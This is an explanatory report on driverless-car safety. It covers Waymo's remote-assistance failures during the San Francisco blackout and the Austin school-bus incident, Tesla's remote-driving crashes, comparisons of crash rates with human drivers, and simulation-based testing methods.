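On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote helper to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

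Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had detected dark signals from about noon and handled them without notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back.

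The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The 1,593 figure is the number of stops, about two per car, although SFCTA and others have described it as the number of stalled cars. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

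In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, so a car that paused for three minutes counts the same as one that blocked a street for an hour.

Some of the longer stops held up emergency vehicles, according to city records. Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Earlier that afternoon, firefighters going to the substation had to move a Waymo themselves, and another Waymo blocked a fire engine in the evening. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one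 took 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher because staff were too busy to write reports. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, which would have disrupted traffic even without robotaxis.

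Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution, when its fleet was much smaller. The requests had worked in smaller outages. Waymo has since let its staff mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an alert. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

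Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to be at fault. He called the problem an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's account, the trouble began at about 5 pm, so this would have stopped service less than an hour earlier. But the firefighters had found a Waymo in their way at the substation soon after 2:20 pm, and Waymo had started recalling some cars at 3 pm because its own depots had lost power. Waymo therefore had reason to prepare for a wider problem well before the requests surged.

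Koopman's description is right about the staffing and the late suspension, but it understates the software's role. The cars were programmed to stop and wait for a confirmation that many of them probably did not need. This cautious default does little harm when one car uses it, but engineers had not planned for hundreds of cars using it at once.

The hotline had also failed earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times over an afternoon, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

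### How many helpers a fleet needs

The blackout overwhelmed a system that seems to cope well on ordinary days. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

helpers busy on average = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, about four helpers are busy on average. If each car instead requests help every five minutes and each answer takes a minute, the average rises to 200, a 48-fold increase. These figures are illustrative, since Waymo doesn't publish its request rate or how long its answers take.

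On an ordinary day the requests are mostly independent. A badly parked van in Phoenix doesn't make a car in Los Angeles more likely to need help. A company can therefore pool its helpers across the whole fleet, and a larger fleet needs fewer spare helpers per car. If a fleet of 1,000 cars has an average of four requests in progress, ten helpers would be enough more than 99 per cent of the time. If the company split those cars into ten separate fleets of 100, each would need two helpers to do as well, or 20 in total.

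A blackout removes this advantage because every car nearby has the same reason to request help. Suppose the 1,000 cars need 200 helpers and have ten, who can each answer one question a minute. Each car then gets an answer every 100 minutes and spends nearly all of that time standing still. Ten more helpers would cut the interval only to 50 minutes. Real cars would do better, since they can often resolve the problem without help, but no realistic number of spare staff would cover a surge of this size.

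The number of helpers needed depends on how closely requests bunch together. If each of the 7,000 crossings in San Francisco had required a one-minute answer, and the crossings had been spread evenly over the six hours before Waymo suspended service, 20 helpers could have handled them. If they had all come within one hour, Waymo would have needed 117 helpers, more than the 70 it later reported having on duty across all the cities it serves.

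Stalled cars also create more work. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so one might have to move before an answer could help the next. This is difficult for a system that handles each car's request separately. Passengers in stuck cars and the police and firefighters behind them also call for help.

A company can therefore gain more from cutting the number of requests than from hiring. When Waymo's staff mark a district as blacked out, that one decision replaces requests from hundreds of cars, but a wrong decision would also affect all of them. A company can also take cars off the road before its staff fall behind. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors its helpers' workload in real time and reduces the number of cars available to riders if necessary.

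Neither measure covers every kind of surge. Waymo's cars stalled in the crowds at San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, months after the company had made its changes for blackouts. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut the phone network at once. Koopman told Insurance Journal that after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

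The companies say their cars stay safe even if no help comes. Aurora, for example, told the senator that a truck that gets no reply will perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a slow connection will cause a crash, though a safely stopped car can still block an ambulance.

### When the helper is wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a helper in Novi, Michigan. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

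This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not explain the helper's mistake. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. But the Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop, and it would probably have stayed stopped if the helper had given the right answer or no answer. The helper was in Michigan, so overseas staffing, which worried the senator, does not explain the error.

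Markey's report says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is more convincing when the advice is a suggested path, which a car can reject if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. When the car has asked a question because its sensor data was unclear, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

Suppose the software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the signals are active, and helpers answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. After a helper answers "No", that chance falls to about 2 per cent, so a car that acts on the likelier answer will go. It would wait only if its software treated passing a loading bus as at least 43 times worse than a further delay. Engineers could also require a second helper to answer without seeing the first one's reply. If both said no, and their mistakes were unrelated, the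 chance that the signals were active would be about one in 4,200. This would be a sensible precaution near school buses, but it would double the number of answers needed.

Tesla's known errors happened while its remote staff were driving. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, so the employee on board asked for help. A remote driver took over, sped up, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another remote driver in Austin hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles per hour. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The details became public in May, when Tesla stopped blacking out the crash descriptions it sends to NHTSA.

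Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash in Houston in July. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* notes that Tesla's report of this crash was the first of its 22 robotaxi reports to list the driver as remote. In November, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five interventions by remote drivers in NHTSA's latest crash reports. This count is one analyst's reading, and an intervention before a crash did not necessarily cause it.

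Both Austin crashes happened at speeds within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to the senator. The limit probably makes such crashes less severe, but it does not stop a remote driver from misjudging where the kerb is. Remote drivers also take over in awkward places, where any driver would be more likely to hit something. Even so, three crashes in 300 sessions would be a serious problem, while three in 30,000 might not be. Tesla does not publish the number of sessions. It says that remote driving is rare, but fewer sessions would mean a higher crash rate.

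### A temporary aid or an unsolved problem

Waymo presents remote help as an extra layer of safety that its cars need less and less. It told the senator that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. This is plausible, because if engineers train the software on the situations that led to requests, similar situations should prompt fewer requests. For example, a car that has learned to pass one badly parked van can probably pass another.

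Critics suspect that remote help hides how much the cars still cannot do. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, and he argues in his report that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. The question about the school bus shows that a car may still need a person to identify something basic, even several months after engineers knew that school buses were a problem.

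The published staff numbers are consistent with both views. With 70 helpers on duty around the clock, Waymo would have 11,760 hours of help a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drove in February. If each answer took 30 seconds and the helpers worked without a break, they could answer one request every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower if that answer time is right, but it could be one request every 30 miles or every 3,000.

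A fall in the rate of requests would not by itself prove that the cars had become better at judging traffic, because engineers can also reduce requests by making the software more willing to go ahead in uncertain situations. Waymo's response to the blackout was partly a change of this kind, since it wanted its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively", and that may be the right decision.

Waymo could support its case by publishing requests per thousand miles for each city, type of question and software version, along with the mistakes its cars made without requesting help. If both fell on comparable roads, the cars would need less remote help as they improved, but if mistakes rose as requests fell, the cars would only be requesting help less often. The share of answers that changed what a car did would also be useful, because confirming what the car was already going to do matters much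 less than giving it a new path. For Tesla, the most useful figures would be the number of remote-driving sessions and the miles driven in them.

These averages would still not show the worst days. Even if each car requested help less often in ordinary traffic, a fleet twice the size could send twice as many requests in a blackout. The evidence from San Francisco suggests that cars need remote help less often in routine driving, but that providing it in a city-wide emergency remains an unsolved problem. To test this, outsiders would need to know the largest number of cars waiting for help at once and the longest wait.

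The companies have reasons for keeping such figures private. Waymo says publishing them would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. May Mobility, a smaller driverless-car company, told the senator that no common standard exists for measuring remote help, so comparisons between companies could mislead. That is a good reason to agree on definitions, but one company's figures could still be compared over time. SFMTA wants the number, length and location of stops on public roads made public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to release even the total for the blackout, though the company disclosed it three weeks later. Waymo already reports its stops to the Public Utilities Commission every quarter, so the commission could publish them without requiring new measurements.

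## What crash records can show about safety

Companies can keep their requests for remote help confidential, but since 2021 NHTSA has required every operator of driverless cars to report crashes. Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage by city. Most of its competitors publish little or none, so most of the evidence on driverless crash rates concerns Waymo.

### Making the two rates comparable

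A crash rate can count either crashes or the vehicles involved in them, and it is easy to confuse the two. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022 over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. Waymo compares itself with the rate for vehicles because a robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes. Measured against the rate for crashes, a robotaxi that crashed exactly as often as a human-driven car would look almost 80 per cent worse.

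Waymo and human drivers also report different kinds of crashes. In 41 per cent of the crashes Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely call the police about such minor crashes. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are harder to overlook.

NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this and gets 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for its own cars, a reduction of 82 per cent. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers a little.

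Location matters more. Waymo calculates its human benchmark from crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. By this method, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The benchmark also changes when the cars drive in different districts. The San Francisco figure was 7.47 in Waymo's data to December 2025 and has since fallen, possibly because the cars now drive more in quieter districts. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

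### Waymo's figures and how certain they are

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The table shows the crashes implied by Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
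| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for any error in the human crash rate used as the benchmark.

The reported reduction in serious injuries has grown with each release. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who analysed nearly 100 million miles of data to mid-2025, found a 91 per cent reduction, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). Waymo reported 92 per cent on 19 March 2026, for miles driven to the end of 2025. Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent on 24 June, for 220 million miles to the end of March. The 95 per cent figure, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, covers data to June.

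This rise is weak evidence that the cars became safer. The percentages imply three serious crashes in both the data to December and the data to June, while the number expected of human drivers grew from 38 to 58. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have been expected to have about two more serious crashes in the extra 100 million miles, with a 17 per cent chance of having none. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" until it obtains one. The data may therefore include new miles before they include the serious crashes that happened during them.

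Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Their study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse. The largest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes.

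The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than human drivers. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86 and 90 per cent fewer, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Other people make these claims against the car's insurer, so the claims partly reflect who was at fault, whereas Waymo's crash counts include crashes regardless of fault.

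### An independent reanalysis

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's record in another way. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They took 977 crashes that driverless-car companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and removed those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real collision. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 159, 64 of which involved Waymos with no human driver.

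Those Waymos had driven about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower (confidence interval 68 to 89 per cent).

This strongly supports Waymo's general claim, although the researchers had to rely on the company's mileage and descriptions. Their judgements also seem reasonable, since police were involved in 16 per cent of the crashes they rated as not worth reporting and 68 per cent of those they rated as clearly worth reporting. But the study was too small to settle every detail. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, based on very few miles. It had three crashes with cyclists, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 62 per cent below the human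 rate to nearly four times as high.

The estimates differ most for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found an injury crash rate 76 per cent below the human one there, while Waymo's latest data show a 90 per cent reduction. Much of the gap comes from which human drivers the cars are compared with. The IIHS researchers averaged the whole urbanised area around the city and got 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark, before its correction for unreported crashes, is about 4.6, and probably better reflects the dense streets where its cars drive.

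The injury figures are harder to interpret because nearly half the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody aboard, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless cars from all companies and found that 28 per cent of their crashes injured someone, against 66 per cent of comparable human crashes. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo can reasonably reply that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82 per cent. But empty driving adds traffic. If half of all miles carry no passenger, an 82 per cent reduction per mile becomes 64 per cent per mile with a passenger.

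Jang also compared the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in an unprotected left turn, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' descriptions, and a check that did not use the model did not confirm the result under every weighting of the human data.

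In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them. The driverless cars may still have contributed to some of these crashes, because braking abruptly or stopping in an odd place can make a crash from behind more likely. Waymo's improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. Its injury crashes of this type fell by 48 per cent, and they now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

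### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles in 2018. If a fleet has fatal crashes at a true rate of r per mile, its chance of driving M miles without one is:

chance of no fatal crash = exp(−r × M)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when r × M is about 3. Under the rule of three, statisticians therefore treat 3 ÷ M as the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate after M miles without a death, because a higher rate would have made that record unlikely. A fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring this bound down to a human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

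Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, made this argument well known in 2016, when no fleet had driven anything like that distance. They also showed that estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent takes much more driving than matching the bound. A fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need more than 40 years. In practice, companies start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes badly wrong, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes.

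Waymo has now driven about 275 million miles, but at least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving its cars. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider, who died. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, and each fatal crash raises the mileage needed to show that its cars' fatal crash rate is no higher than human drivers'.

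| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound | Miles needed to match 1.1 per 100 million | Miles needed to match 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ M | 273 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ M | 431 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ M | 572 million | 286 million |

The last column uses a fairer human rate. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, whoever caused it, and covers ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo operates. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with two fatal crashes, slightly short of the 286 million miles needed for this comparison. It has probably passed that distance since, but another fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 350 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths,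 and it does not publish a separate rate for them.

### What a software update does to the record

All these totals combine many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because smaller samples would give less certain results, and notes that researchers pool different carmakers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. But a new release can introduce a fault, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. If each major release counted as a new driver, Waymo would have to drive the 275 million miles again for each one, which would take almost 16 months.

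Serious crashes are too rare to reveal a bad software update quickly. In five weeks the fleet drives about 20 million miles and averages 0.2 serious-injury crashes. If an update tripled that rate, the fleet would still have about an even chance of going five weeks without one. Counting injury crashes of any kind would reveal the problem sooner, because tripling their rate would mean about 40 in five weeks instead of 13.

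Outsiders can learn something about Waymo's recent software by subtracting one of the company's data releases from the next. The data to June 2026 include 61 more injury crashes than the data to December 2025, over roughly 100 million more miles. That is 0.61 crashes per million miles, compared with an earlier rate of 0.71. The newer software therefore seems to have done at least as well on average, though a six-month average could hide one bad update. The Los Angeles Times also found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

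IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But he said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and read every description by hand, and their results stop at the end of 2024.

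### Tesla's claim about FSD

Tesla's most prominent safety figures are for FSD (Supervised), which has a human driver. In July 2025, its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car using FSD was ten times safer. In November, Musk showed shareholders a chart in which Tesla claimed 85 per cent fewer crashes. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing.

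Their main objection was that Tesla compared different kinds of crash. It counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla could have used the same federal data to compare airbag crashes with airbag crashes. Reuters found that the mismatch inflated FSD's apparent safety by a factor of three, so correcting it alone reduces "ten times safer" to roughly three times.

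Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks recent safety features. Koopman told Reuters that "any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car", whether a person or software is driving it.

The mix of roads can also distort the result. According to Motorhead, non-highway driving made up 36 per cent of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42 per cent in October 2026. Suppose all drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and three elsewhere. A fleet that does 58 per cent of its driving on highways would have 1.84 crashes per million miles, while one that does 30 per cent there would have 2.4. The first fleet would look 23 per cent safer even though both drive equally well. Comparing each kind of road separately removes this effect, but owners may still switch FSD on mainly for easier trips, which would make it look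 safer than it is.

Tesla did not reply to Reuters. The objections do not show that FSD makes driving more dangerous, and an attentive driver with FSD may well crash less than one without it. A fair test would compare Teslas of the same age, on the same roads, with FSD on and off. But it would measure the human and the software together, so even a good result could not show how often the software would crash without a human driver.

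### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's driverless taxis appear separately in NHTSA's crash reports. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in those reports from May to September 2026, against nearly 2 million driverless miles since January. That is about 12 crashes per million miles. Three of the 24 happened while a remote employee was driving.

That figure is not comparable with the 4.06 crashes per million miles that IIHS found for human drivers, because companies must report minor crashes that most people would not. Only 22 per cent of the driverless crashes in the IIHS sample were serious enough to include in the comparison. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, which is better than the human rate, but at 50 per cent it would be 6, which is worse. Tesla's share is probably above 22 per cent, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, but determining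 it would require reading the 24 crash descriptions.

There have been too few injuries to show whether Tesla's driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. Motorhead mentions one crash in which someone needed hospital treatment, which conflicts with the title of Tesla Mag's October report that the driverless fleet had no injuries. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about three injury crashes in 2 million miles. With only one case, Tesla's true rate could be far below the human rate or nearly twice as high, so neither Tesla's claims of safety nor Motorhead's claim that the taxis are now less safe than humans has much support yet.

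### The child struck in Santa Monica

The human averages in these comparisons include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called that standard "way too low" when it reported on the IIHS study. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them, but it can model how such a driver would have responded in a particular crash.

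In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

Waymo's researchers call the modelled driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", as TechYes explains. The model estimates how quickly such a driver would respond to a danger and how they would try to avoid it. NIEON is therefore a much stricter standard than the average driver.

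Waymo's comparison measures how much earlier the car braked than the modelled driver would have. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the three speeds in Waymo's account put the difference at about 2.3 metres, or 0.3 seconds at 17 miles per hour. The earlier braking benefited the child, since an impact at 6 miles per hour is much less dangerous than one at 14.

The dispute is about what happened before the child appeared. Waymo's model assumes a human driver approaching at the same speed as the Waymo, but a careful driver might have slowed earlier because of the school and the parked cars. Suppose that driver approached at 12 miles per hour, took 0.8 seconds to respond and braked equally hard. In the distance implied by Waymo's figures, the driver would have stopped about a metre short of the child. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off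 time, and the NTSB has opened its own investigation. Waymo's model is good evidence that the car reacted well, but it can't show whether the car approached cautiously enough, because it takes the approach speed as given.

### Harm that leaves no crash report

Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched one of its cars. It leaves out a collision between two drivers steering around a stalled Waymo, and it leaves out the 40-minute delay of an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The benchmark also covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure safety on freeways, where California's DMV barred Waymo from driving after incidents that injured nobody.

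Waymo's defenders can reply that injuries matter most, and that bad driving should eventually cause them. The company's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. If Waymos often drove dangerously around people on foot, they would surely have had more of these crashes.

The reply works for common dangers but not for rare ones. Suppose that driving past a loading school bus carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring a child. Waymos could do it 1,000 times and still have a 90 per cent chance of injuring nobody. The crash record would look excellent, but few parents would accept the practice. Passing the bus is also illegal even when nobody is hurt, and a person with 30 years of safe driving still gets a ticket for it.

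A low crash rate is a good reason to prefer Waymos to average human drivers, but it does not excuse a known fault, as Koopman argued about the school buses. Waymo could fix the fault and keep the low crash rate. Judging complaints about obstruction also requires a separate measure, such as minutes of blocked road per thousand miles, for both robotaxis and human drivers.

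## Testing for situations that have not yet occurred

A crash record builds up only after cars have been on the road, often for hundreds of millions of miles. Before a company releases new software, it needs evidence of how the car will behave in situations its fleet has rarely or never encountered. Engineers get this evidence by replaying altered versions of recorded drives, searching for scenarios that make the software fail, generating scenes with a learned model, and staging events on closed tracks.

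### Changing a recorded drive

Suppose a car once followed a van that braked for a dog. Engineers load the recording into a simulator, start a few seconds before the van brakes, and let the new software drive. They can then turn that one recording into 500 tests by combining ten braking rates, ten following distances and five moments for the dog to appear. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this log-replay simulation in *Sim2Val*. It can give engineers real and simulated results to compare for the same situation.

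In the simplest simulations, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, a lorry behind may hit the car, although a real driver would have slowed down. More elaborate simulators replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react, and recreate what the sensors would detect from the car's new position.

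A test that takes less computing than full simulation measures only how far the software's planned path is from the recorded one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared seven driving systems and found no correlation between this distance and how well they drove in a simulator where their actions affected what happened next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that scores from a newer substitute for full simulation, which tests driving in two four-second stages, correlate closely with full-simulation scores. Both papers compare one kind of simulated test with another, so neither shows how well the scores predict driving on a road.

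### Searching for what makes the planner fail

Engineers can also describe a situation with a few numbers and look for the values that cause a crash. If a van cuts in d metres ahead while travelling v metres per second slower than the car, the car has to brake at v² ÷ 2d to avoid hitting it. When the van is 5 metres per second slower, shrinking the gap from 10 metres to 2.5 raises the required braking from a gentle 1.25 metres per second squared to a hard 5 metres per second squared.

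Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to identify which combinations occur in real traffic. They left out those that need almost no braking and those that no driver could survive, and ran the most tests on those that need the hardest braking. They built similar tests for 13 other skills and ran all 14 on Autoware, an open-source driverless system, which passed six. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 per cent of runs.

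The researchers deliberately chose these ordinary skills. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which over 90 per cent of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A company that tested only unusual situations could therefore miss those in which most of its crashes happen.

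Fixed scenarios can only reveal faults in situations that somebody has described, so the team also had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town. At each step, the simulator calculated how critical each possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle would be:

criticality = probability that a human driver makes the manoeuvre × probability that it causes a crash

It then made the most critical vehicle more likely to do something dangerous. This revealed faults the researchers had not been looking for. In a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then froze if another car edged over in one particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light to let a crossing car pass, because its prediction software did not account for the other driver's red light, a limitation already listed in the software's manual.

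*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide the ones it generates in simulation, which should reduce the number that are physically possible but would never occur on a real road.

### Scenes from a world model

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to an action. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced one that generates both camera images and lidar data. The driving software uses this output to choose how to steer and brake, the model generates what the sensors would detect next, and the cycle repeats. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator that runs in the same loop with driving software.

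Waymo's engineers can change the car's own actions in a simulation, for example by replaying a drive in which it gave way to see whether it could safely have gone. They can also change the scene by moving other road users or changing the traffic lights, and can request conditions such as fog at dawn by describing them in writing. They can even convert an ordinary dashcam video into the data that a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

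Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. It can therefore produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, and the company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Simulators that only reconstruct recorded scenes have trouble when the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one, because the original cameras did not record what is there. A world model generates plausible views of the missing areas.

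Simulated sensor data can be plausible without being accurate, and Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the simulated data match real data. Accuracy is hardest to check for the scenes where the model is most useful. If no Waymo has scanned an elephant, engineers have no real lidar data to compare with the simulation.

Testing a car in a realistic scene also requires somebody to decide what the car should do there. One of Waymo's examples of a simulated scene was a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Two months later, a Waymo in San Antonio detected a flooded road and drove into it. The example doesn't show which flood tests Waymo had run, but the company could evidently simulate a flood before its cars reliably stopped for one.

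### Dummies and virtual traffic on a real track

Tests on closed tracks use real tyres, brakes and sensors. Liu's team mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over without damaging them. A satellite receiver on a Tesla Model 3 triggered the platforms, but the Tesla had to respond using only its own sensors. It passed all ten tests, five with each dummy. The car ran an old software release, FSD 12.5.5. Ten tests are also too few to establish reliability, since a system that failed one such test in four would still have a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten. The researchers presented the tests as a demonstration of the method, not an assessment of Tesla.

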